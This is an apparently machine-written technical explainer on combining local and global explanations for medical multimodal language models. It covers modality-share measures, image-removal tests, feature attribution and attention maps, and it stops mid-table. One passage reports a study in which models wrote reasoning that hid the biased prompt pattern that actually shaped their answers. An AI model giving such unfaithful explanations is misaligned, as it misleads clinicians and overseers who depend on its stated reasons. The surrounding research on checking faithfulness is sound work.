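# Combining local and global explanations for medical multimodal large language models

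## Medical multimodal models and the two kinds of explanation

A medical multimodal large language model (LLM) takes medical images and text as input and produces text. It can answer a question about a chest X-ray or draft a radiology report. Many papers call such a system a medical vision-language model. Its behaviour comes from billions of parameters that nobody can simply read as reasons, so a clinician gets an answer without an account of where it came from.

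Researchers try to explain medical multimodal models in two ways. A *local explanation* describes why the model gave a particular output for a particular input. A *global explanation* describes what the model represents or relies on across many inputs. In *Multimodal Large Language Models in Health Care*, AlSaad, Abd-alrazaq and colleagues (2024) called for frameworks combining the two for medical models.

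For example, a doctor might refer a patient for a chest X-ray with a note that mentions heart failure. A model receives the X-ray, the note and the question "Is there cardiomegaly?" (an enlarged heart), and answers "Yes". Radiologists usually check for this on a frontal X-ray by comparing the width of the heart's shadow with the width of the chest, and treat a ratio above one half as enlarged. But heart failure and an enlarged heart often occur together, so the note alone makes "Yes" a good guess. The answer doesn't show whether the model used the X-ray, the note or both.

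### From pixels to an answer

MedGemma, Google's family of medical models, is convenient to study because anyone can download its weights, and several explanation methods need access to a model's internals. Google's *Introducing MedGemma 2* presents the newest generation, which is based on the general-purpose model Gemma 4, but the announcement is mostly about tools and patient records. How the model processes an image is easier to follow in the preceding version, MedGemma 1.5, which Golden and Mahvar (2026) introduced in January 2026 in *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from Google Research and Google DeepMind, gives the numerical details.

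The X-ray first goes to a vision encoder, a separate network that turns pixels into vectors. MedGemma 1.5 uses MedSigLIP, an encoder with 400 million parameters that first appeared in the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). According to Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*, its pre-training data included chest X-rays as well as skin and eye images. The encoder accepts images of 896 × 896 pixels. The report for version 1.5 equates 85 scan slices with 21,760 vision tokens, or 256 vectors per image. If these form an even 16 × 16 grid over the image, each stands for a square 56 pixels wide, and the heart's shadow in the running case would cover perhaps a few dozen of them. But the encoder mixes information between patches, so a vector that nominally stands for a patch of heart also carries information from elsewhere on the film.

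A projection converts each encoder vector *vᵢ* into a vector *zᵢ* of the same length as the vectors for words, so that the language model can process it. In the simplest designs, the projection is a single learned matrix *W*, and *zᵢ* = *Wvᵢ*. AlSaad and colleagues give the general-purpose model LLaVA as an example of this approach; Flamingo instead connects the encoder to the language model through extra attention layers. The projected vectors, called *image tokens*, enter the language model in one sequence with the word tokens of the note and the question.

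The language model itself is a decoder-only transformer, as Google's *medgemma 4b pt* specifies for the first MedGemma, and version 1.5 keeps the same architecture. Attention layers let each position in the sequence draw on the positions before it. At the end the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the whole calculation for the next one. The probability of the *k*-th output token is therefore

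*p*(*yₖ* | *z₁* … *z₂₅₆*, *e₁* … *eₘ*, *y₁* … *yₖ₋₁*),

where the *z* are image tokens, the *e* are the tokens of the note and the question, and the earlier *y* are words the model has already written. Two things follow for the running case. If the model answers at once, a single step decides the matter, and an explanation can start from the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No". If it writes a paragraph of reasoning first, the answer also depends on that paragraph. In either situation nothing in the formula obliges the model to give the image tokens any weight.

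Benchmark scores do not show which part of this chain is responsible for a result. For version 1.5, Google froze the vision encoder and trained only the language model. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 59.8 on SLAKE, down from its predecessor's 72.3, and 48.1 on VQA-RAD, down from 49.9. Both benchmarks consist of questions about medical images, and the scores measure word overlap with the reference answer. Since the encoder had not changed, the cause is presumably the language model or the prompts, which Google had also revised, but the scores do not show which.

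### What counts as local and what counts as global

The distinction between local and global explanations is older than today's language models, but AlSaad and colleagues took their version from a survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The survey sorts methods for explaining language models into four local and four global families; the journal version by Zhao and colleagues appeared in February 2024. A later survey, *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), defines local explanation formally. A local method takes the model *f* and one input *x* and returns a simpler function *g* that a person can interpret, with a penalty Ω(*g*) that grows with the complexity of *g*. A global explanation describes the model's components (neurons, layers, larger modules) and what they have come to encode, without reference to a particular *x*.

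Among local methods, feature attribution scores each part of the input, such as a word or an image patch, by how much it contributed to the output. Attention-based explanation uses the weights that the model's attention layers assign to each token. Example-based explanation shows how changing the input changes the output, or which training cases influenced the output. In natural language explanation, the model itself or a second model writes a reason for the answer.

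Among global methods, probing trains a small classifier on the model's internal activations to test whether they contain particular information, such as heart size. Neuron analysis looks for individual units that respond to a recognisable pattern. Concept-based explanation measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to a concept that people have defined with examples. Mechanistic interpretability aims to identify how components connect into circuits that carry out a computation.

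Zhao and colleagues surveyed text models and developed this scheme for models like BERT, which typically have up to a billion parameters and which developers fine-tune for one task, such as classifying sentences. They were more doubtful about larger models that people steer with prompts. In their view, such models' reliance on reasoning makes explanations of single examples "much less meaningful", and the more compute-intensive techniques become infeasible at hundreds of billions of parameters. MedGemma 1.5 is a prompted model, so the objection applies to it, but less strongly. With 4 billion parameters, it needs far less compute, and a yes-or-no question about one finding is close to the classification tasks that suited the local methods. A full radiology report is harder to explain because every sentence in it is a separate output with its own causes.

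Papers also draw the line between local and global explanations in different places. *From Understanding to Utilization* (2024) counts the analysis of a transformer's internal blocks as local, while *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) sorts methods by the architecture of the model they explain. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same four global families. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the local/global split and notes that language researchers tend to favour local explanations because single predictions are easier to inspect. "Local" and "global" are probably best understood as names for two questions, since one tool can serve both. For example, a picture of the attention weights on one X-ray is local, but Zhao and colleagues class the classifiers they train on attention heads as global.

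### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of either kind can be judged on its faithfulness and its plausibility, which people easily confuse. *Faithfulness* is how closely the explanation matches what produced the model's output, and *plausibility* is how right it looks to a human expert. Evaluators measure plausibility by asking people, or by comparing the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important with those that human annotators marked. Measuring faithfulness requires an experiment on the model.

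Zhao and colleagues describe two common measures. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its original answer on the full input *x*, and let *r* be the part of the input that the explanation singles out. Then

- comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*), which should be high, because removing the real reasons ought to hurt;
- sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone), which should be low, because the real reasons ought to be enough by themselves.

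In an invented example, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.92, and a radiologist approves of an explanation that highlights the heart. Blanking out the heart region lowers the probability only to 0.88, a comprehensiveness of 0.04, whereas deleting the words "heart failure" from the note lowers it to 0.45. The explanation is therefore plausible but not faithful.

Faithfulness measures have weaknesses. A film with a blank square looks like nothing in the training data, so the model's answer may change because the image is damaged rather than because the hidden area mattered. Zhao and colleagues also report that the explanation that scores best on one measure can score worst on another. A low score is therefore a reason to doubt an explanation and run a second test.

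The two properties can differ widely in written reasons. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "(A)". GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 wrote out reasoning that did not mention this pattern's influence. Those models are now old, but a newer model's written reasons are also output from the same process as its answers, and need checking like any other output.

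The same applies to the bounding boxes that MedGemma 1.5 can draw around anatomical structures on a chest X-ray. Their overlap with the reference boxes (shared area divided by combined area) averages 38.0%, up from 3.1% for the first 4-billion-parameter version. A correct box around the heart is evidence that the model can locate a heart on request, but it doesn't show whether that region affected the earlier "Yes".

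### Why one kind is not enough

Suppose a heatmap for the "Yes" answer shows strong attribution over the heart. Even if the map is faithful, which tests of such maps often put in doubt, it marks only a location. On an X-ray, that location could contain the outline of an enlarged heart, a pacemaker lead, or the wires that hold the breastbone together after heart surgery. Patients with leads and wires have heart disease more often than other people, so a model could learn to answer "Yes" from the hardware, and the heatmap would look much the same as if it had used the heart's outline.

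Suppose a researcher has studied the model across thousands of X-rays and found an internal feature that tracks heart size. This shows that the model contains information about heart size, but not whether it used that information for this patient. The feature could be active even if the model based its answer on the words "heart failure" in the referral note.

Showing the two findings side by side does not fix the weakness of either, because both can be true even if the model based its answer on the surgical wires or the note. Connecting them requires evidence from this one case that the heart-size feature was active on this film, that the outlines of the heart and chest activated it, and that changing the feature changes the answer. In such an explanation, the local part identifies the patient and the location in the image, and the global part gives the meaning of what the model computed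 there.

### The call for an integrated framework

In a broad survey of multimodal models in health care, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in September 2024, AlSaad and colleagues discuss interpretability as one of four technical challenges. They argue that clinicians should be reasonably able to explain how a complex model contributes to a recommendation, because they answer to patients and regulators. They list the eight families from Zhao and colleagues and recommend using explanations to debug and improve models. They also propose integrated frameworks for medical models that would combine local and global explanations and handle images and text together. Clinicians would comment on the explanations, and developers would use the comments to make continuous improvements.

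AlSaad and colleagues suggest this direction but built no system to follow it. They do not specify how to combine local and global results or how to test the combination. They describe integrated frameworks as an effective approach but report no experiment comparing one with an alternative. The paper's only demonstration concerns a different task. It uses CONCH, a model for microscope images of tissue, to score how well two slides match written prompts such as "invasive ductal carcinoma", and it gives no explanation for the scores.

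Clinician feedback also calls for caution. A radiologist can judge whether an explanation makes medical sense (its plausibility), but she cannot tell by looking whether it matches the model's computation (its faithfulness). Zhao and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all. If developers tuned explanations only for clinicians' approval, the explanations in the running case would probably show a neat outline of the heart for every "Yes", even when the answer came from the referral note. Feedback could still help, for example by identifying surgical wires as a possible shortcut, provided that someone then tests the model for it.

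AlSaad and colleagues also argue that explanations should follow a patient over time and cover more than one type of data. They want the latter because explaining a single modality misses the interaction between modalities. For the patient with the referral note, this is the most pressing gap, because even a detailed explanation of the image alone would leave out the two words that may have decided the answer.

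## How much of an answer comes from the image and how much from the text

A heatmap over an X-ray shows how an effect is spread across the image. It usually doesn't show how large the effect is, because plotting software rescales the scores so that the strongest patch gets the brightest colour. If the referral note almost determines the answer and the X-ray changes the probability of "Yes" by only a thousandth, the heatmap could still show a convincing bright area over the heart. A reader therefore first needs to know the image's *modality share*, the part of the output credited to the image rather than the text.

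This is a practical problem with some medical models. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-Med-7B, an open medical model, on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The model answered "Yes" to all 2,513 questions for which it gave a usable answer, whichever X-ray it received. A heatmap for one of those answers could at most show which parts of the X-ray slightly changed the model's score.

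### Splitting the credit between two inputs

For the patient with the heart failure note, we could run the model four times on the question "Is there cardiomegaly?", with and without each input. The probabilities are invented.

| Input besides the question | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Note only | 0.70 |
| X-ray only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Together the inputs raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.80, so there is 0.70 of credit to divide. The difficulty is that the division depends on the order. If the note comes first, it adds 0.60 and the X-ray adds only 0.10. If the X-ray comes first, it adds 0.50 and the note 0.20. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a payout among cooperating players, is the average over all orders. With two players, that gives

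- text = ½ [(0.70 − 0.10) + (0.80 − 0.60)] = 0.40;
- image = ½ [(0.60 − 0.10) + (0.80 − 0.70)] = 0.30.

The two values add up to exactly 0.70, so the text's share is 57% and the image's is 43%. An input that never changes the output gets a value of zero.

The same four numbers can be used to check whether the inputs overlap. The interaction is the effect of both inputs together minus the sum of their separate effects: 0.80 − 0.70 − 0.60 + 0.10 = −0.40. A value of zero would mean the effects simply add up. A positive value (synergy) would mean the model needs both inputs at once, as it would for the question "Does the X-ray support the note?" The negative value indicates redundancy. The note and the X-ray both point to an enlarged heart, so either one adds little once the model has the other.

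A removal test can mislead because the X-ray and the note are partly redundant. Removing the X-ray lowers the probability by only 0.10, and removing the note lowers it by 0.20. Together these tests account for only 0.30 of the 0.70, and someone who ran only them might conclude that the X-ray hardly mattered. The Shapley value also gives each input half of the 0.40 overlap, which raises the X-ray's share from 0.10 to 0.30. A doctor may reasonably want to know both whether the model would have said much the same without the X-ray, which removal tests, and how much the X-ray contributes on average with and without the note, which the Shapley value measures.

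The two Shapley values already add up to the total, so the interaction is not a third share of credit. Showing it separately requires subtracting it from the Shapley values first, as *MSCR* (2026), a paper on training models to use all their modalities, does to define a "main effect". In the running example, this gives 0.60 for the note, 0.50 for the X-ray and −0.40 for the overlap.

In *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026) applied these calculations to models that predict survival with brain tumours from microscope slides and gene activity, using data from 575 patients. In four model designs, the slides accounted for 37–44% of the output, the genes for 52–60%, and the interaction for 3–5%. The most accurate designs had no more interaction than the least accurate one. When the interaction is that small,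 a researcher can explain each input separately and put the explanations side by side. With an interaction of −0.40, two separate explanations would count some of the same contribution twice.

Swift and colleagues calculated the values on the model's raw log-risk score, because converting it to a risk would add interactions that are not in the model. The same concern applies to probabilities, which flatten out near 0 and 1. In the running case, the choice of scale makes little difference. The image's share is 44% on the log-odds scale and 43% on the probability scale, and the interaction is negative on both.

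### From two inputs to many patches and words

MM-SHAP (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) is the best-known early measure of modality share. Parcalabescu and Frank criticized tests that compare a model's accuracy with and without the image. If a model answers incorrectly in both conditions, its accuracy doesn't change and the test assigns the image no importance, even though the model may have relied on the image and misread it.

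Their measure therefore uses the model's output, right or wrong. Each word and each image patch is a player. The program hides random subsets of players, replacing words with a mask token and setting patches to zero, and estimates a Shapley value φ for each player from the changes in output. The text share is then

Σ|φ| over the words ÷ Σ|φ| over the words and patches,

and the image share is the rest. With *p* players there are 2ᵖ subsets, so Parcalabescu and Frank sampled only 2*p* + 1 of them and divided most images into just 16 patches. Of the models they tested, CLIP used the two inputs about equally, LXMERT leaned towards the image, and versions of ALBEF leaned towards the text. All three predate today's multimodal LLMs, but the measure itself is still in use as a baseline.

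The MM-SHAP formula adds absolute values, so positive and negative contributions don't cancel. If the heart patches raise the probability of "Yes" by 0.20 and the lung patches lower it by 0.20, the image has no net effect but still gets a large share. MM-SHAP's percentages therefore need not match those of the two-player calculation.

MM-SHAP also doesn't show which words interact with which parts of the image. For this, Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, calculate an interaction for every pair of a patch *i* and a word *j*. They draw a random subset *S* of the other patches and words, and compute

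*v*(*S* with *i* and *j*) − *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S* with *j*) + *v*(*S*),

where *v* is the model's score for the answer. This is the calculation that gave −0.40 above, and the method averages it over many subsets. The result is a grid of positive (synergistic) and negative (suppressive) values. The synergy ratio is the sum of the positive values divided by the sum of all absolute values.

The medical test used GestaltMML, a model that diagnoses rare genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. In a correct diagnosis of Cornelia de Lange syndrome, the question interacted positively with the area between the eyebrows, the eyes and the groove above the lip, which show typical signs of the syndrome. The synergy ratio was 0.54, compared with 0.46 in a case the model got wrong. Averaged over patients, the ratio was 0.61 for Cornelia de Lange syndrome, 0.59 for Noonan syndrome and 0.54 for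 Angelman syndrome, which affects the face least. This order makes sense, but it is based on only three syndromes. The ratio is also a weak guide to correctness in general, because it averaged 0.52 both on this medical dataset (63% accuracy) and on a set of everyday photographs (75% accuracy).

Words and patches can interact negatively because they support the same answer, as "heart failure" and the patches over the heart probably would in the running case, so a negative value does not mean that something went wrong. The amount of computation is another obstacle. The number of model runs grows with samples × patches × words, so 128 samples, MedGemma 1.5's 256 image tokens and a text of 100 tokens would take about three million runs. A researcher would first have to group the patches and words into larger pieces.

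### LEMON, one simple model for all inputs

*LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) gets both the modality shares and a ranking of patches and words from one calculation that takes less compute. It extends LIME, an older method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around that case.

1. Divide each input into pieces that can be switched on or off, such as image regions, words, and individual vital signs. Choose a neutral replacement for each.
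2. Switch off a random set of pieces, run the model, and record its score *y*. The vector *z* lists which pieces were on (1) or off (0). Repeat this *N* times (800 in the tests on everyday photographs).
3. Give each run a weight π, which is higher the closer the altered input is to the original. LEMON measures the distance within each modality before combining the results, so that an image with many pieces doesn't drown out a short note.
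4. Fit one linear model, the surrogate, which predicts *y* as β₀ + *z*·β.

The fit minimises

(1/2*N*) Σ π (*y* − β₀ − *z*·β)² + λ(1 − ρ) Σₘ τₘ‖βₘ‖₂ + λρ‖β‖₁.

The first term is the prediction error. The second can set all coefficients of modality *m* to zero together, which removes a modality that explains nothing. The third removes individual pieces within the remaining modalities. The constants λ and ρ set the strength and balance of the two penalties, and τₘ corrects for the size of each group of coefficients. A modality's share is its fraction of the total absolute weight in β.

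A linear surrogate has no interaction term, so its explanation would not show that the note and the X-ray overlap. Fitted to the four runs of the running case with equal weights and no penalties, it would assign 0.40 to the note and 0.30 to the X-ray, the same as the Shapley values. But it would predict 0.90 for both inputs together, whereas the model's output was 0.80.

On questions about everyday photographs, with CLIP as the model, LEMON needed about 2,700 model runs per explanation, compared with 96,000 for MM-SHAP and 181,000 for DIME, another extension of LIME. Qin and colleagues tested faithfulness by deleting the highest-ranked pieces first and measuring the fall in the score. LEMON averaged 1.10, between DIME (1.28) and MM-SHAP (0.76), but results varied so much between cases (standard deviations of 2.5 to 2.9) that the averages are a poor guide to any one explanation. LEMON was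 also less repeatable than DIME, with a rank correlation between repeated runs on the same case of 0.68, compared with 0.92 for DIME.

The clinical test used CaMCheX, which is a classifier, not a language model. It takes a chest X-ray, the clinical text and a table of vital signs, and outputs probabilities for a list of findings. The average shares were 0.68 for the image, 0.26 for the text and 0.06 for the vital signs. For the 11 cases of cardiomegaly, they were 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. The eight most heavily weighted image regions covered a median of 97% of the area that radiologists had marked, although only 41% of their weight fell inside it.

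These figures come from 24 cases, limited to findings that the model gave a probability of at least 0.7 and that a radiologist had marked on the X-ray with high certainty. Such findings are easy to see, so the image share is probably higher than it would be in ordinary practice. One case outside this pattern resembles the running example. CaMCheX gave a probability of 0.977 for edema (fluid in the lungs), and the clinical text contained the word "edema". LEMON gave that word a weight of 29.66, while the next-highest weight was 0.18. A natural follow-up would be to delete the word and run the model again.

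### Removing, blanking or swapping the image

Simpler tests change the whole image and count the answers that stay the same. They need only the model's answers, not its internals or probabilities. *Text-only agreement* is the percentage of questions that get the same answer with a blank image as with the real one. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of how rewording a question changes medical models' answers, used a white square as the blank image. It found agreement of 84–89% for MedGemma-27B, depending on the type of question.

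A model can use the image and still have high text-only agreement. In the running case, the model answers "Yes" at 0.80 with the X-ray and "Yes" at 0.70 without it, so the answers agree even though the image's share is 43%. Text-only agreement measures how often the image decides the answer, and the image seldom does when it and the text provide redundant information.

Other studies measure how much accuracy models keep without images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading general-purpose models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and the medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer. In a second experiment, they trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it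 beat the multimodal models, and radiologists by more than 10%.

The percentage of accuracy a model keeps without the image overstates its reliance on text, because it includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model with 70% accuracy would keep about 71% of it by tossing a coin. Asadi and colleagues tried to correct for blind answers by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which removed about three quarters of each benchmark. On the remaining questions in a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from random choice among five options, so the filter seems to have biased the benchmark against the models as well as removing bad questions.

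The size of the drop varies between models and between tasks:

- *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) used 60 Italian exam questions chosen because they require the image. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, a blank placeholder lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 27.9% and that of three other models by 2.4% to 8.5%.
- *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) reports drops of 6.9 to 19.6 percentage points for small open models. Two of them fell to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, apparently because they kept choosing the same answer position.
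- In *SurgCheck* (2026), a model fine-tuned on questions about surgery identified the action with 79.4% accuracy with the image and 72.6% without it. Questions that name the instrument give much of the answer away.

Swapping in another patient's X-ray gives the model a real film instead of an unnatural blank image. For each question about a finding, Lotfinia and colleagues tried two replacements, one with the same label as the original (both with cardiomegaly, for instance) and one with the opposite label. They then counted how many of each model's correct answers changed. A model that uses the finding should change its answer often after an opposite-label swap and rarely after a same-label swap.

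| Model | Changed, same label (%) | Changed, opposite label (%) | Difference | Accuracy on all 2,548 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 68.8 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 65.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 46.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.9 |

(The difference uses only questions with a valid answer after both swaps, which is why Gemma's is not an exact subtraction.)

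MedGemma 1.5 clearly uses the X-ray, yet it kept nearly half of its correct answers when the finding was reversed. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it was reversed, so simply counting changed answers would overstate how much its answers depend on the finding. Accuracy doesn't reveal these differences. A text-only, 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma scored 55.3% on the same questions, above both Mistral and LLaVA-Med. It scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, mainly because it usually answers "Yes".

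Even swapping in an X-ray with the opposite label doesn't show whether a model uses the finding itself. The replacement X-rays were chosen only by label, so a model that relies on surgical wires instead of the heart's outline could also pass the test.

### What an absent image or note should mean

All of these methods must replace the missing input with something, and none of the usual replacements is neutral. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, MedGemma 1.5 answered "No" to every question about a finding. With no image, it answered "Yes" to 8.1% of these questions. Gemma refused to answer any of them without an image, and refused most of them when given a cat photograph, responding that the image contained no chest. Accuracy without the X-ray therefore depends on a model's default answer and on how many of the correct answers are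 "No".

This directly affects the Shapley values. Suppose a researcher repeats the four runs of the running case with noise instead of no image, and the model treats noise as a film without findings. The probability with only the note falls from 0.70 to 0.20, and with neither input from 0.10 to 0.05. The other two probabilities stay at 0.60 and 0.80. The text's Shapley value is now 0.175 and the image's is 0.575, so the image's share rises from 43% to 77%, even though the patient, the model and the answer are the same. The interaction changes from −0.40 to +0.05, so the redundancy disappears.

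Real measurements also depend on what replaces the missing input. In one of their brain tumour models, Swift and colleagues found an interaction of 3.0% when they replaced the input with the average over all patients, 3.5% with a random other patient's data, and 12.1% with zeros. They attribute the higher figure to the zeros being unlike anything in the model's training data. The choice mattered less in *MedProb* (2026), which used probing classifiers on two general-purpose models to compare black images with mismatched ones on two medical benchmarks. The accuracies differed by 0.7 to 2.6 points. But *MedProb* trained new classifiers for each condition, so they could adapt to it, which a finished model cannot do.

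The wording of the prompt also matters. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was left out without any mention. When the missing image was not mentioned, models often described an image that did not exist. Reports of removal tests should therefore include the exact prompt.

A note is no easier to remove than an X-ray. Deleting it entirely leaves a question that still names cardiomegaly. Writing "no clinical history available" adds a statement of its own, and a note from another patient may contradict the film. Deleting only the words "heart failure" tests the suspected shortcut most directly, but it credits the rest of the note with nothing. (Records in which an input really is missing raise separate problems, because hospitals don't omit tests at random.)

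The replacement should depend on the question the explanation is meant to answer. The closest test of whether this patient's X-ray mattered, given the note, is to keep the note and swap in several films with normal-sized hearts. These films should be from the same view, because the heart looks larger when the beam enters from the front, as it does in most bedside X-rays. For the systems that use the image, Lotfinia and colleagues found that the gap between opposite-label and same-label changes fell from 22.7 to 41.8 points on the full set to 16.1 to 33.5 points when they kept only the questions where the views matched. Some of the apparent response to the finding may therefore have been a response to the view.

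## Feature attribution and attention maps

If the answer in the running case changes from "Yes" to "No" when a researcher swaps in films with normal-sized hearts, the X-ray clearly affected the answer. A radiologist would then want to know which part of it mattered. *Feature attribution* is meant to identify that part by assigning scores, which software usually displays as a heatmap over the film. An *attention map* looks similar but shows attention weights.

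Most of these methods are older than multimodal language models and were designed mainly for image classifiers. Applying them to a model that writes text requires some decisions that the finished heatmap doesn't show.

### Choosing the output to explain

Every attribution method explains a single number *s*. A classifier outputs one for each label, and for a direct yes-or-no answer, *s* is the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No". For a generated sentence, researchers have to choose how to combine the probabilities of all its tokens.

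One option is the log-probability of the whole sentence,

*s* = Σₜ log *p*(*yₜ* | image, text, *y₁* … *yₜ₋₁*).

The program keeps the original words fixed and recalculates their probabilities for each altered image. If the model wrote a new sentence for each image, random differences in wording would be mixed with the effect of altering the image. The drawback is that a fall in the probability of "The" counts as much as an equal fall for "enlarged".

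Another option is to explain one clinically important word, but the choice of word matters. Suppose the model wrote "The heart is enlarged, in keeping with cardiomegaly". Suppose also that hiding the heart in the image lowers the probability of "enlarged" from 0.80 to 0.30, but that of "cardiomegaly" only from 0.95 to 0.94, because the model can infer the second word from the first. A heatmap for "cardiomegaly" would then be almost blank, even though the diagnosis came from the film. Explaining the first word that states the finding is safer, as is explaining the difference between the model's scores for that word and its opposite (here "enlarged" and "normal").

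### Maps from gradients

A gradient, ∂*s*/∂*x*, is the rate at which *s* changes when *x* changes slightly. *Grad-CAM* (2016) applies gradients to the last convolutional layer of an image network, which holds a set of coarse grids *A*ᵏ, each recording where the network detected one kind of pattern. The method calculates

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*s*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ and then mapᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏᵢⱼ),

where *Z* is the number of cells in a grid. The weight αₖ is large if *s* would rise when pattern *k* became stronger, and the maximum removes places that count against the answer.

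A transformer's language layers have no spatial feature grids, so researchers use the hidden states at the image-token positions and have to choose which layer to take them from. After the final layer, the gradient at those positions is exactly zero, because the model computes its answer only from the last position in the sequence. In the middle layers, the vector at a patch's position may contain much information that didn't come from that patch.

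Ordinary gradients also fail when the evidence is overwhelming. If *s* rises with *x* until *x* = 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at *x* = 2 is zero, although *x* produced the whole effect. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input *x*′ to the real one:

IGᵢ = (*xᵢ* − *x*′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*s*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* dα.

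In the example, with a baseline of 0 and a slope of 1 on the rising part, the average gradient is 0.5. Multiplying it by 2 gives 1, the full change in *s*. The scores for all inputs add up to *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′), a property called completeness. The path can also run through word vectors, so one calculation can score "heart failure" and the heart patches on the same scale.

A computer approximates the integral in steps, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) gives 20 to 300 steps as enough for an error within 5%. Choosing the baseline is harder. A black image is the usual suggestion for photographs, but the factor (*xᵢ* − *x*′ᵢ) is then zero for every black pixel, so those pixels all score zero. Air is black on an X-ray, so if a model correctly recognised a collapsed lung from the black space around it, the map would show almost nothing in that space.

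Integrated gradients owes its reputation largely to its axioms. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later work found counterexamples to the original claim that no other method satisfies these axioms, and they prove uniqueness under four other sets of conditions. Such proofs concern how a method divides credit among inputs for a chosen baseline. They don't show that removing the highlighted patches would change the model's answer. *Axiomatic Attribution* also does not address interactions between inputs.

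### Maps from hiding parts of the image

Occlusion is the most direct method. The program covers the patch in row *r* and column *c*, runs the model again, and records

δ(*r*,*c*) = *s*(original) − *s*(patch covered).

Hiding each patch of a 16 × 16 grid in turn takes 256 model runs. This method can miss evidence that is redundant across patches. An enlarged heart, for example, covers dozens of patches, and hiding one still leaves its outline visible, so every patch may score near zero even though the answer depends on the heart as a whole.

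*RISE* (2018) hides many patches at once. It draws a coarse random grid of visible and hidden cells, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount, and runs the model on the masked image. After many masks *M*, the score of pixel *i* is

*aᵢ* = E[*s*(*x* ⊙ *M*) · *Mᵢ*] / E[*Mᵢ*],

where ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel. If the masks are strictly on or off, this is just the average of *s* over the runs in which pixel *i* was visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out.

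Estimating a small average effect takes many runs. Suppose showing one patch raises *s* by 0.01 on average, while *s* varies between masks with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 64 masks, half of them showing the patch, the standard error of the difference is 0.05, five times the effect. Reducing it to 0.005 takes 6,400 masks.

### Maps from attention

In each attention head, position *i* draws on position *j* with weight

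*Aᵢⱼ* = softmaxⱼ(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*),

where *qᵢ* and *kⱼ* are vectors of length *d* that the model computes from the two positions. The softmax makes the weights for each *i* add up to 1. A raw attention map takes the weights of the last position before the answer, keeps those for the image tokens, averages them over some heads and layers, and arranges them as a grid. The same set of weights covers the words of the note, which the map leaves out.

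A large weight doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. The head sums *Aᵢⱼvⱼ* over positions *j*, where *vⱼ* is the content it copies from position *j*, and that content may be small or irrelevant to the answer. A raw map also doesn't depend on *s*, so the map at the position before the answer is the same for "Yes" and "No".

Attention rollout tries to follow information through all the layers. It mixes each layer's weights with the identity matrix *I*, to allow for what a position keeps of its own content, and multiplies the results:

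*R* = *Ã*_L · … · *Ã*₂ · *Ã*₁, with *Ã* = ½(*A* + *I*).

Attention maps built by multiplying attention matrices across layers were designed for encoders, where every position can attend to every other. In a decoder such as MedGemma's, positions can attend only to earlier ones, so repeated multiplication shifts weight towards the start of the sequence regardless of what the image shows.

Gradient-weighted attention brings the output back in. For *H* heads, it calculates

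*G* = (1/*H*) Σₕ max(0, *A*ₕ ⊙ ∂*s*/∂*A*ₕ),

which keeps only attention that would raise *s* if it increased. Some versions combine layers afterwards, much as rollout does.

Signs of problems with attention maps appeared early in radiology. *That's the Wrong Lung!* (2022) examined a model that matches report sentences to image regions, and found that replacing "left" with "right" in the sentence barely moved the highlighted region.

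The methods differ greatly in the access they require. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran all seven on open models and reported the times below in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
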